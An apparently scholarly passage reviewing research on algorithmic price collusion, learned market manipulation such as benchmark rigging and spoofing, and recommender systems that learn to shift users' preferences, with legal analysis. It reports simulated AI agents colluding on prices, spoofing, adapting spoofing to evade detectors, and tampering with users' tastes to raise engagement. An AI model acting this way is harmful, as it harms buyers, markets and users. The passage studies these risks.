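Most programs also failed to respond sensibly to a rival that did punish undercutting. One scripted rival charged a high price until the other seller undercut it, then charged the competitive price for ever. Of the 2,048 programs, 1,577 undercut this rival within four periods and never got the high price back. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two punishing policies by hand in the same table format and both worked, so the table was large enough to hold such a policy.

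The last test measured how much a seller could gain by undercutting in the best possible way. Once the rival's policy is frozen, a computer can find the best plan against it exactly, because only one player is still making choices. On average, the best plan earned 17.5% more than the program's own policy. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already playing their best reply, and only one pair had both programs doing so.

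The forced cut loses money even though a profitable plan exists, because it lasts only one period, after which the program returns to its old policy and takes part in the price war. The best plan does not have to return to that policy. Suppose the rival's table happens to raise its price to 1.82 after one particular pair of low prices. A seller that knew this could undercut, steer prices to that pair, and then undercut again, as often as it liked. Trial and error leaves many erratic rows in these tables.

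### Why the harm survives and the deterrence reading does not

Buyers facing a trained pair of algorithms pay about 1.78 for something that would cost 1.47 under competition, or 20% more. The audit's findings do not change this loss, which is the same whatever keeps the price up.

Deterrence means that sellers keep their prices high because undercutting would be unprofitable. But the audit found that almost every seller could earn more by undercutting skilfully. On this account, prices stay high because the programs stopped experimenting before they found a better strategy.

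Some of the audit's findings are weaker evidence than others. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) describes a Q-learning program from a simpler market with six prices. The program charges 4 if both sellers charged 4 in the previous period. It charges 1 after almost any other combination, but returns to 4 once both sellers have charged 1. Two copies of this program would also return to the high price from every starting point and answer a price rise with a cut. Yet the program deters undercutting. A seller that cuts from 4 to 3 earns 180 instead of 120, but in the next period it earns 30 instead of 120. The cut pays only if the seller values the next period's profit at less than two-thirds of this period's.

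The universal return and the response to price rises therefore show that the forced-cut test cannot establish punishment, though punishment may still occur. The 17.5% figure is the main evidence against deterrence.

That figure comes from only one demand formula, one list of prices, one discount factor and the simplest kind of learner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained most of their pairs for a fixed time, whereas Calvano and colleagues waited until the policies had settled. In the audit, the gain from the best plan fell to 10.4% when five pairs were retrained under the original stopping rule, though five pairs is a small sample. The best plan also requires complete knowledge of the rival's table and a rival that never changes it. A competitor in a real market would have neither and might gain much less.

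An earlier finding was that the programs lose only about 0.2% by not playing their best replies. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that calculation let a program change only one price before returning to its learned policy. If they are right, both figures can be correct, but the 0.2% figure does not show that the programs are hard to exploit.

Prices also depend on the set-up. In the audit, lengthening the price list from 15 to 200 prices without extra training lowered the average price from 64% to 23% of the way to the single owner's price. Calvano and colleagues still found 70% of the extra profit with 100 prices, though they measured profit instead of price and trained the programs differently.

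### How a price gets stuck

*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026; first circulated in May 2025) proves that a high price can become permanent without any punishment. The programs experiment for a fixed time and afterwards always choose the highest entry in the relevant row. Suppose that both programs have just charged 1.78 when experimentation stops, and that 1.78 has the highest entry in that row for each of them. Charging 1.78 for ever is worth 0.323 / (1 − 0.95), or about 6.5. If no other entry in the row is above that, both programs will keep charging 1.78 permanently. Each program corrects only the entries it uses, so the entry for 1.62 stays as it is, even if it is far too low.

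Lock-in can happen even when every entry in the table starts at zero. The proof relies on one case, where both programs happen to pick the high price in every period of the experimental phase. For two sellers and 15 prices, the probability guaranteed by the proof is at most 1 in 50,625. The theorem therefore shows that lock-in is possible, but not how often it occurs. The same proof works for the competitive price, so chance during the experimental phase can decide which price the sellers end up charging.

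Chica and colleagues also allow that punishment may be learned. If a program has experimented for a long time, its low estimate for undercutting may reflect how rivals actually responded. In the main version of the 2020 experiment, the programs corrected each entry about 20 times through random choice alone, so they had certainly tried undercutting. But they gained much of that experience while the rival was also choosing at random, so it may have been a poor guide to how the rival would react once trained.

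### The case for genuine collusion

In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) accept that some high prices are "spurious", meaning that the programs have merely missed a chance to earn more. They argue that the high prices in their own study reflected genuine collusion, and that whether high prices are genuine or spurious depends on how the programs experiment.

One study compared two ways for pricing programs to experiment in a market where each unit costs 1. Among programs with no memory, those that experimented at random almost always settled on about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Others started with inflated estimates of what each price would earn, so they tried each price until its estimate fell to a realistic level. Their prices stayed well above the competitive price. When programs had a memory and experimented at random, prices were low when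 the discount factor (the weight given to future profits) was low, and rose as it increased.

If the programs were merely getting stuck, it is hard to see why programs that experiment at random would do so only when punishment is possible and the future matters. This pattern is the best evidence for genuine collusion. The audit kept the discount factor at 0.95 throughout, so its results do not explain the pattern.

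Calvano and colleagues reply that well-known punishing strategies also punish price rises, but admit that this is puzzling in programs that learn by trial and error.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The audit confirms that the programs' responses make the obvious price cut unprofitable, but it describes the deterrence as incomplete. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether a threat should count as collusion if it fails to deter a better plan.

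### Faster learners and mixed markets

The original programs needed roughly a million periods. If prices changed every hour, that would be more than a century.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) shortened this to 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly prices. Its programs use neural networks instead of a table, so each observation also improves the estimates for similar prices. Over 100 runs they captured about 30% of the extra profit on average, less than the 40% that sellers choosing prices at random would make in this market. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 36% of tests, and when it was profitable the gain was usually tiny. Frick repeated some cuts for five periods but did not calculate the best possible plan, so the audit's main objection could apply to these programs too.

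Another of Frick's results may matter more in practice. A different learning method captured over 80% of the extra profit in around 5,000 periods, or about seven months if prices are set hourly. It was the fastest route to high prices in these simulations, and it charged them whatever the rival did, without using punishment.

Real sellers may not have matching software, and their managers can interfere. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, found that ordinary Q-learning programs rarely reached high profits for every seller when their learning settings differed. Normann and colleagues had 300 people set prices in a laboratory. One group had no program, another could let the punishing program described above set prices for them, and a third could get its advice and override it. Between 45% and 86% of those with access to the program used it, depending on the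 group and the round. By the last round, prices were highest in the group without the program, because people in the other groups had overridden it or undercut it.

Language models can also reach high prices, though they are not simple learning systems. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested the cheapest models from four companies in markets with four sellers. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude captured 79% of the extra profit, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT captured none because its prices drifted above even the level a single owner would set. Mixing the models did not reliably lower prices.

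### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu had no record of which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, so the researchers used the adoption decisions of each brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt.

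According to Lee's summary, margins in local markets with two stations rose when both adopted pricing algorithms, but not when only one did. Frick puts the increase at almost a third and notes that it built up over a couple of years.

The study provides much weaker evidence about what caused the increase. Grondin and colleagues point out that companies may introduce better demand forecasts together with learning software, and data on margins cannot separate the two effects. But a station with better forecasts should gain even if its neighbour has none. The increase appeared only when both stations adopted the software, which suggests that the programs' reactions to each other matter. Those reactions could be learned punishment, a price that got stuck or a rule that a programmer wrote, and the researchers could not inspect the software to find out. Two years is also far too short for the Q-learning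 programs in the simulations to learn to collude. Calvano and colleagues say that field studies typically cannot identify the mechanism.

Normann and colleagues cite later studies of other markets, by Musolff (online sellers) and by Calder-Wang and Kim (rental housing), as further evidence that pricing software can raise prices or help sellers coordinate. These studies make it more credible that the harm occurs outside the laboratory, but there is much the same difficulty in establishing its cause.

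### The missing agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, all of which require some form of agreement. Sellers that reach high prices without an agreement are generally acting lawfully, and Chica and colleagues note that this also applies to sellers whose programs never communicate. European Union law also covers "concerted practices", which are looser than agreements, but it lets each firm adapt independently to what it sees its rivals do.

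The rule has a practical basis, since a court could hardly order a petrol station owner to ignore the price displayed across the road.

Software causes no special legal difficulty when people agree on prices first. In *United States v. Topkins*, a 2015 case, poster sellers on Amazon's marketplace agreed on their prices and then wrote code to carry out the agreement. The simulated sellers had no such agreement. Their owners could have bought the programs separately, set each one to maximise profit and never spoken to one another.

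A program cannot be a party to a contract or a conspiracy, so it would be difficult to argue that learned threats amount to an agreement between programs, even if the threats were real. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think their findings weaken that argument further, because they found no scheme of threats to compare with an agreement.

The cause of the high prices also affects the remedy. If coordination depends on a particular pairing, a regulator could disrupt it by making one seller replace or retrain its program. This worked well when the programs had stopped learning. But when Calvano and colleagues matched trained programs with new partners and let them keep learning, extra profit fell from 85% to about 20% and then recovered much of the loss. The new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original training time. Disruption might therefore lower prices only temporarily if the software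 keeps learning.

### Shared pricing software

The law is easier to apply when competitors use the same software company. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords. The department alleged that landlords gave RealPage confidential data about their flats and that the software used it to align their rents. The claim did not depend on programs learning to collude by themselves, because the landlords' exchange of information through RealPage could count as the communication that the simulated sellers lacked.

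In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement under which RealPage would stop using competitors' non-public data to set rents when the software runs. RealPage could still train its models on such data if it was at least 12 months old. The company did not admit wrongdoing.

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to all industries. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitors' data, confidential or not, to recommend or influence a price. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing another person into adopting the price it recommends.

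AB 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit. A complaint under California's antitrust statute must make a conspiracy plausible, but it no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. The claimant still has to prove the case at trial.

If two sellers each develop their own learning program, the programs would normally fall outside AB 325's definition of a common pricing algorithm, since the sellers do not share them. Even if the sellers bought the same product, a claimant would have to show a conspiracy or coercion. AB 325 therefore does not prohibit high prices that independent programs reach.

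Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, describe San Francisco's 2024 ordinance as an outright ban on automated rent-setting. They object that it also bans software that would make the housing market more competitive.

### Testing the prices instead

Hartline and colleagues propose that regulators examine a seller's pricing data to test whether it was pricing as profitably as it could in the market it faced. A competitive seller should pass, but one that repeatedly forgoes profitable price cuts should fail, whether because it fears punishment by rivals or because its program got stuck at high prices. The regulator would not need to find an agreement or read the program's code.

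The test measures calibrated regret, which in simplified notation is:

regret = max over f of (1/T) × Σ_t [ profit_t(f(p_t)) − profit_t(p_t) ]

- T is the number of periods in the data, and p_t is the price the seller charged in period t.
- f is any rule that replaces each price the seller used with another, such as "charge 1.62 wherever you charged 1.78".
- profit_t(p) is what the seller would have earned in period t at price p, with the rivals' prices unchanged.

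In the simulated market, a seller that always charges 1.78 when its rival also charges 1.78 earns 0.323 a period, but could have earned 0.355 by charging less. Its regret is about 0.032 a period, or 10% of its profit. A seller at the competitive price has zero regret. The formula holds rivals' prices fixed, so a seller cannot justify a high price by arguing that a cut would have started a price war.

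A weaker test would compare the seller's record only with the best single price it could have charged throughout. Hartline and colleagues show that this test is not enough by constructing a market in which both sellers pass it, even though one manipulates the other's learning program into charging high prices much of the time.

An auditor also has to estimate what a seller would have earned at prices it did not charge. An earlier version of the proposal solved this by requiring every seller to use every possible price occasionally. The 2025 version drops the requirement. For prices the seller never used, the auditor assumes the highest regret consistent with the data, and the seller passes if its regret is still low.

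The main weakness is that profit depends on cost, which the auditor may not know. If a rival charges 1.78, the same price is far too high for a seller whose units cost 1, but it is the best reply for one whose units cost about 1.35. Hartline and colleagues found in simulations that Q-learning sellers with supracompetitive prices could pass the audit when the auditor allowed a wide enough range of costs. The auditor would therefore have to establish what costs are reasonable in that industry, a case-by-case inquiry that a simple statistical rule is meant to avoid.

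## Do trading algorithms learn to manipulate markets?

In simulated markets, several programs rewarded only for profit have learned to push prices up or down, or to mislead others about how much people want to buy or sell. In the United States and the European Union, a trader who deliberately does either commits market manipulation and can go to prison. Sellers have more freedom, since they may lawfully charge high prices, directly or through programs, if they never agree on those prices with each other.

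### Losing money to move a benchmark

A financial benchmark is a published figure used to set payments in contracts. The best known was LIBOR, an estimate of the rate at which banks could borrow from each other. More than $300 trillion of loans depended on it, and courts have convicted several people of rigging it. A benchmark calculated from real trades is harder to rig, but a trader can still profit by losing money on a few trades to move it if a much larger contract pays out on the result.

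Barr, Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman built a legal argument on this possibility in a 2021 draft, *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?* They put a learning program into a simulated market. Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman had used the same kind of market in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (2019), but with a manipulator programmed by hand.

In the 2019 version, ten background traders and the manipulator trade one security over 10,000 time steps. The security's underlying value fluctuates around 100,000. Each trader arrives about once every 200 steps, receives a rough estimate of the value, cancels any earlier order and offers to buy or sell one unit. The background traders follow a fixed rule, asking for a random profit of up to 1,000 on each trade, and have no stake in the benchmark. No trader can own more than ten units or owe more than ten.

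The benchmark is the volume-weighted average price of all the trades, and the manipulator has holdings outside the market that depend on it:

benchmark = Σ (pᵢ × qᵢ) / Σ qᵢ

total profit = trading profit + ψ × benchmark

- pᵢ and qᵢ are the price and quantity of trade i. Every trade here is for one unit, so the benchmark is a plain average.
- ψ (psi) is the size of the outside holdings, either 40 or −40. At 40 the manipulator gains 40 for every point the benchmark rises, and at −40 it gains 40 for every point it falls.

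Suppose the average covers 20 trades and the manipulator, who holds 40 units, pays 1,000 too much in one of them. The average rises by 50, which adds 2,000 to the value of the holdings. The trade looks foolish on its own, but it leaves the manipulator 1,000 ahead.

The hand-programmed manipulator could shift its order prices by 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 in the direction that suited its holdings. Shearer and colleagues ran each combination of strategies at least 50,000 times and looked for combinations in which no trader would do better by switching strategy. In every market they tried, they found such a combination in which the manipulator shifted its prices by 2,500. It made less from trading than it would have without shifting its prices, but its gains from the benchmark more than made up the difference.

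The background traders gained too, because the manipulator bought from them at high prices or sold to them at low ones. Most of the cost fell on those holding the other side of the benchmark contracts, who took no part in the market. So the traders best placed to notice the odd orders had no reason to complain.

In the learning version, the program's only reward was its total profit, and it learned to trade at a loss to move the benchmark. Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, report the same pattern of gains and losses whether the strategy came from a hand-written rule or from deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks.

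The researchers used a neural network because a table could not cover enough situations. A trader's situation can include current prices, the time left, its own holdings and the average so far. Sorting five such readings into 20 bands each would give 3.2 million situations. A network can generalise between similar ones. The program still counts as a simple learning system, but nobody could read its policy quickly.

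### The outside holdings in the reward

The program manipulated the benchmark because its reward included the outside holdings. If ψ were zero, the 1,000 overpaid in the example would be lost, and a competent learner would stop overpaying. An investigator could test the program's goal by retraining it with the sign of ψ reversed and checking whether it then pushes the benchmark down.

In this case, somebody made the reward for trading a security depend on the value of the firm's benchmark contracts, whereas the designer in the frozen flat case had left water damage out of the reward. A lawyer can ask that person why they did this, who approved the decision, and whether anyone looked into the trading losses.

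A firm that holds both a security and a contract linked to it has legitimate reasons to reward its trading program for total profit, because it will want to manage the two together and its shareholders care about the total. The choice is therefore weak evidence that anyone wanted the benchmark manipulated, but better evidence that somebody could have foreseen it, since the reward formula gives a cash value to every point by which the benchmark moves. The firm could have rewarded the program for trading profit alone and left the contracts to a separate system.

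Leaving out the holdings would not prevent manipulation in general, however. Other programs have learned to manipulate without any.

### Orders placed to be cancelled

Spoofing is placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. A spoofer who wants to buy cheaply places large sell orders, waits for others to lower their prices in response, buys, and then cancels the sell orders. In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang and Wellman model spoofing as a tactic that misleads traders who predict prices from the order book (the list of unfilled orders) but cannot mislead traders who ignore it.

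*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) does not show that programs can discover spoofing by themselves, although it is sometimes cited as evidence that they can. Its simulated trader moves through a small grid of investment levels towards a target, and an obstacle in the grid represents a contract that is hard to trade. The trader can take honest steps, or spoofing steps that shift the obstacle. From one starting point, spoofing reaches the target in two steps instead of four. The researchers wrote the spoofing steps and their effects into the model, then calculated the best policy directly. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) point out in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* that the program did not have to learn the manipulation because it was built into the model.

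The model is more useful for studying penalties. When Martínez-Miranda and colleagues raised the penalty for a spoofing step from 1 to as much as 4.53, only honest steps were optimal. Making spoofing unreliable was less effective, since spoofing was optimal in some situations even when a spoofing step shifted the obstacle only 10% of the time. The penalty worked because the researchers included it in the reward. A regulator's fine doesn't affect how a company's program behaves until someone at the company changes the program or its reward.

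*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2023) provides better evidence that a program can discover manipulation. Byrd first put a hand-coded spoofer into a simulated stock market and trained a recogniser to detect its sequences of orders. Byrd then replaced the spoofer with a learning program rewarded for profit, and the program learned spoofing as the most profitable strategy. According to the summary in *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), it needed only the ability to place and cancel ordinary orders. When Byrd used the recogniser to adjust the program's reward, the program stopped spoofing and still made money, though less than before.

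A developer could therefore have prevented the spoofing by giving up some profit, at least in this simulation. But a recogniser trained on one hand-coded spoofer might miss a different style of spoofing. In later work by Wang and Wellman, described in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a spoofing strategy could be adapted to evade a series of better detectors, but the changes made the strategy less effective.

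*Decoding the Game* (2024), a doctoral thesis, reports that traders with private information learned to manipulate a simulated market using Q-learning, a simple learning algorithm. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, tested a more elaborate system, in which a learning trader controlled a language model that posted to a social media feed read by other traders. The trader, a narrower program than the language model, learned to increase its profit by changing the sentiment of the posts, which the language model then worded.

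### Manipulation with real trades alone

A program can also manipulate a price without fake orders or outside holdings. Tsaknaki and colleagues simulated a market in which every purchase pushes the price up permanently and every sale pushes it down, by an amount that depends on the size of the trade:

price shift = θ × |v|^δ

- v is the number of units traded in one step.
- θ (theta) sets the overall strength of the effect, here 0.0001.
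- δ (delta) sets how much the size of a trade matters, here 0.1.

With δ at 0.1, a trade six times as large moves the price only 1.2 times as far. A trader can therefore push the price up with many small purchases, then sell everything in a few large trades before the price has fallen much. Each trade also has an immediate cost that grows with its size, which limits how large a trade is worth making.

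The market runs for 21 steps. If the trader may use only one buying speed and one selling speed, the best plan under the paper's formulas is to buy about 0.18 units a step for 18 steps and then sell about 1.1 units a step for three. The trader buys at an average of 0.00077 above the starting price, sells at an average of 0.00109 above it, and ends with a profit and no holdings.

The learner was model-free and had no access to the formula. At moderate volatility it found profitable manipulation even with fairly little data, and it outperformed a rival method that was given the correct form of the formula but had to estimate the numbers in it. At low volatility the rival method did better because its estimates were very accurate. At high volatility neither method could find the manipulation.

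The experiment by Tsaknaki and colleagues shows that a learner can find an opportunity to manipulate a market without a description of the market or an example to copy. It does not show how often such opportunities arise in real markets, because the researchers chose a market that they had already proved could be manipulated.

### Traders that hold back together

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied collusion between trading programs in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. In their simulations, the programs act as speculators with private information about an asset's value. When one program trades heavily on that information, the price reveals it and less profit remains for the others. The programs learned to trade less heavily and kept their profits above the competitive level without agreement, communication or intent. Market prices then reflected less of what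 the informed traders knew, which harms anyone who relies on those prices.

Two mechanisms produced this result, and they resemble the rival explanations for high prices among sellers. In one, the programs learn to trade heavily after a price movement that suggests another program has done so, which punishes that program. In the other, a few unlucky losses lower a program's estimate of the value of heavy trading, and the program stops trying it. The second mechanism can operate in noisy markets, where the price does not reliably show whether another program has traded heavily.

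### Has it happened in a real market?

*The Agentic Regulator* concludes from earlier studies that learned spoofing arises often and disrupts markets, but those studies used simulations. No court or regulator appears to have documented a program that learned by itself to manipulate a real market.

In the known cases of algorithmic market manipulation, people designed the strategy. Athena Capital Research, a New York trading firm, paid a $1 million penalty in 2014 after the Securities and Exchange Commission found that it had used a program to move closing prices with bursts of trades in the last seconds of the trading day.

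The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because investigators who find suspicious orders normally look for a message or instruction that explains them, and a learned policy might leave neither. However, real firms restrict what their programs may do, and the failure at high volatility suggests that manipulation may be hard to learn in a noisy market.

### Intent in American law

American manipulation offences require different states of mind. For the traditional offence in commodities markets, a regulator must prove that the defendant could influence the price, that the price was artificial, and that the defendant caused the artificial price and specifically intended to do so. For securities fraud, the Supreme Court held in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) that the claimant must prove scienter, a guilty state of mind close to intent. Negligence is not enough, although most appeals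 courts accept recklessness.

In 2010 Congress widened the powers of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives. *Revolution in Manipulation Law*, by Abrantes-Metz, Rauterberg and Verstein, analyses these powers. Under a rule the CFTC adopted in 2011, recklessness is enough for liability if the defendant used a manipulative or deceptive scheme. The 2010 legislation also prohibited spoofing, which it defines as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution.

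The first criminal conviction for spoofing came in 2015, against the trader Michael Coscia. In about ten weeks of 2011, he made $1.4 million with programs that placed a small genuine order on one side of the market and large orders on the other, then cancelled the large ones within a fraction of a second. The programs' developer testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act like a decoy. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the appeals court upheld the conviction, relying partly on how he had the programs designed.

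If Coscia had bought a learning program and rewarded it for profit, the order records might have looked the same, but there would have been no such testimony. There might also have been no prohibited act to prove. Honest traders constantly cancel orders, and an order is a spoof only if it was placed with the intent to cancel it. If no person had that intent, no spoofing took place (whether the program could have had it is a separate question).

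The benchmark program raises a similar difficulty because its losing trades were real and anyone could have taken the other side. American courts disagree about whether a trader's purpose alone can make such trades manipulative. If the trades would be unlawful only because of that purpose, a firm that lacks it has not broken the law by making them.

The people running a program can find out what it does, which narrows this gap. Suppose a compliance officer sees that a program cancels 99% of its large orders moments after the price moves, and the firm keeps using it. A prosecutor could then argue that the firm knew, and a regulator could argue that it was at least reckless. Published experiments make both arguments easier, because a firm can't as easily claim that it could not have imagined the risk. A firm that never checked what its program does still escapes liability for these offences,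 because failing to test it may well be careless, but carelessness is not enough for any of them.

### Effects in European law

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since July 2016, defines manipulation largely by its effects. Under Article 12, a person manipulates the market by making a trade or placing an order that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that holds a price at an abnormal or artificial level. The article also covers manipulating the calculation of a benchmark, and it expressly includes algorithmic orders and cancellations. The basic definition does not require intent for trades and orders. A defendant is not liable if they show that they had legitimate reasons and complied with a market practice that the regulator has accepted.

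A firm whose program learned to spoof would probably be liable under this definition, because placing and then cancelling large orders gives a misleading signal however the program came to do it. The benchmark trader's firm would probably be liable too. The gap in American law is therefore mostly absent from the EU's administrative offence, for which the maximum fine on a company must be at least €15 million or 15% of its annual turnover. The gap remains in EU criminal law, because the accompanying directive requires member states to criminalise manipulation only when it is serious and intentional.

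Either system is harder to apply to the speculators that jointly limit their trading, because they place no false orders and a price that reflects too little information is not obviously artificial.

Azzutti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, still finds significant gaps in the EU rules, including uncertainty about what they prohibit and enforcement that differs between member states. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* treats the assessment of manipulation as scienter-based. This is hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 12, but it may describe how authorities apply the article. The regulation does not define exactly what makes a price artificial, and the easiest way to explain why a price was artificial is often to point to what the trader was trying to do.

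### Would a rule without intent catch honest traders?

Azzutti proposes a harm-centred definition of manipulation, with separate layers of administrative and criminal liability. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* recommends replacing the scienter test with a test of market harm and making enforcement more uniform across the EU. It also recommends giving more power to ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, and using private "bounty-hunters" to help enforce the rules.

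Honest trading also moves prices. Many manipulation cases have involved "banging the close", which means trading heavily while a benchmark is being calculated. But in *Banging the close*, Saakvitne (2016) shows in a model that this also happens when a trader executes orders as well as possible. A dealer who has promised to sell a client euros at the 4 pm benchmark rate has to buy them. Buying around 4 pm keeps the dealer's cost close to the price the client will pay, and also pushes up the benchmark.

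The same difficulty arose in a real case, *CFTC v. Wilson* (2018). The trading firm DRW held interest-rate futures whose daily settlement price depended on bids made in a 15-minute window, and it repeatedly bid in that window. The CFTC sued and lost. The court accepted that DRW believed the contract was worth more than its settlement price, and found that the CFTC had not proved that the price was artificial. DRW might well have lost under a rule that depended only on whether the bids had moved the price.

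A narrower rule could cover trades that make sense only because of their effect on something else the trader holds. It would cover the benchmark manipulator, and a regulator could apply it by recalculating the manipulator's profit with ψ at zero. But it might also cover an honest hedger, because people often accept a small loss on one trade to reduce a risk elsewhere. A rule against particular patterns of orders, which is roughly what Byrd's recogniser detects, has a similar weakness. A crude pattern would include firms that quote prices all day, because they cancel most of their orders as the market moves.

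Any definition based only on conduct would therefore catch some honest traders, and how serious that is depends on the penalty. Wrongly making a trader give up the profit from a set of trades is tolerable, but wrongly imprisoning one is not. The EU already divides its law roughly along these lines. The United States could add a civil offence based on effects, with a defence for trades made for legitimate reasons, and leave its criminal offences unchanged. The defence would make purpose relevant again, but the firm, which has the reward function and the test records, would have to prove that its purpose was legitimate.

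## Do recommendation algorithms learn to change their users?

A recommendation algorithm, which chooses the next post, video or article for each person, might increase its reward by changing what that person likes, just as a trading program can by moving a price. In simulations, programs have learned to change users' preferences. Experiments on real platforms show that the choice of posts affects users' feelings and opinions, but not that any platform's algorithm chooses posts because of those effects.

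### Pleasing users or changing them

Social media companies earn money from advertising, so they want people to keep using their platforms. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that this aim is too general to determine which posts to show each user. A typical system removes clearly illegal posts, selects candidates from the rest and ranks them. The ranking usually relies on countable signs of engagement, such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time.

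A system with that reward can do well by finding content the user already likes or by making the user easier to please. Suppose a program recommends ten videos a week for two weeks to someone who clicks on 50% of cooking videos and 40% of political ones. In this invented example, a week of political videos raises the user's click rate on them to 80%, while a week of cooking videos changes nothing. Recommending only cooking videos gets 5 + 5 = 10 clicks, and recommending only political videos gets 4 + 8 = 12. The political videos get one fewer click in the first week but three more in the second.

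A system that only predicts the next click would start with cooking, which has a 50% chance of a click against 40% for politics. A Q-learning program with a weekly discount factor γ compares 5 + 5γ for cooking with 4 + 8γ for politics, so it chooses politics whenever γ is above one-third. With γ at 0.9, the table's entries for the first week settle at 9.5 for cooking and 11.2 for politics. The program needs only a record of what it showed last week, and its table contains no description of the user's tastes.

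The calculation doesn't depend on whether the change is good for the user, so the result would be the same if the second kind of video taught people to play the piano.

### What the simulations found

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, pointed out that a system scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score by making its users more predictable or by driving away those who are hard to predict. To find out when a learner discovers such strategies, they built a small test in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but a full point less in the next. A program that learns only from the current round's reward should therefore always defect.

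The basic short-sighted learner almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Cooperation became common in large populations, even though each copy still learned only from its current reward. Q-learning with a discount factor of zero also failed in three of five runs, cooperating 80–90% of the time. It tended to repeat its last action, so it usually cooperated when its previous cooperation was raising its reward, and its value table credited the current choice instead of the previous one.

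In Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, showing readers an article makes them more interested in similar articles, and readers who like what they see come back more often. The recommender is a small neural network that predicts clicks. Over 20 runs, population-based training made it accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further. Their interests drifted under ordinary training too, because the drift was built into the simulation. The experiment shows that changing the training method can increase the drift even when the measure of success stays the same.

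*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses table-based Q-learning, the same method as the heating controller. The program makes 30 recommendations to one of five simulated users, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. It counts its recommendations from each source and the user's clicks, which gives almost two million possible situations. The "strong left" user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing items and 10% of the others. Each time partisan users receive an item from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on their own side's items, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this much simplified rule on research suggesting that opposing views can polarise people.

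The program learned to spend roughly the first quarter of a session identifying the user's side. In the second quarter it mostly recommended items from the opposing side, which the user rarely clicked, and in the second half it recommended items from the user's own side. For the strong-left user, replacing eight left-wing items with right-wing ones loses about 2.4 clicks at the starting probabilities. If that pushes the user to the 75% limit, the last 15 items bring in about 5.3 extra clicks.

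Opposing items did not polarise the centrist user, and the program recommended what that user already preferred. This is good evidence that the tampering served to increase the reward, because the program did not tamper where it would have achieved nothing. Kasirzadeh and Evans use the same idea in their definition, under which a program exploits tampering if the same training would have produced a different policy in a world where recommendations did not affect later preferences. Kenton and colleagues propose a similar test for agents.

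A cruder program, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to the most successful source, earned similar totals. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept leading to the tampering policy although a safer one was available. The similar totals also mean that a company in that position could give up the tampering and lose little.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares a short-sighted recommender with one trained on long-run engagement. Its simulated users have tastes represented as points on a circle, and they gradually adopt tastes that they expect the available content to satisfy. Users choose less randomly in some parts of the circle, so a recommender can get more engagement from users whose tastes lie there. The paper also scores the chosen items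 by the tastes users had at the start, and by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Engagement | Scored by original tastes | Scored by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender earned 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its users got no value from what they chose, judged by their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, but less. The penalty largely prevented the shift and cut engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe that loss as slight, but a company that sells advertising might not consider it slight.

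They also say they chose a set-up in which a long-run learner would act on its incentive, and that real settings may differ. In all three studies, the algorithm could gain by changing the simulated users, so, like the market simulations, the studies can't show how often an algorithm could gain by changing real ones.

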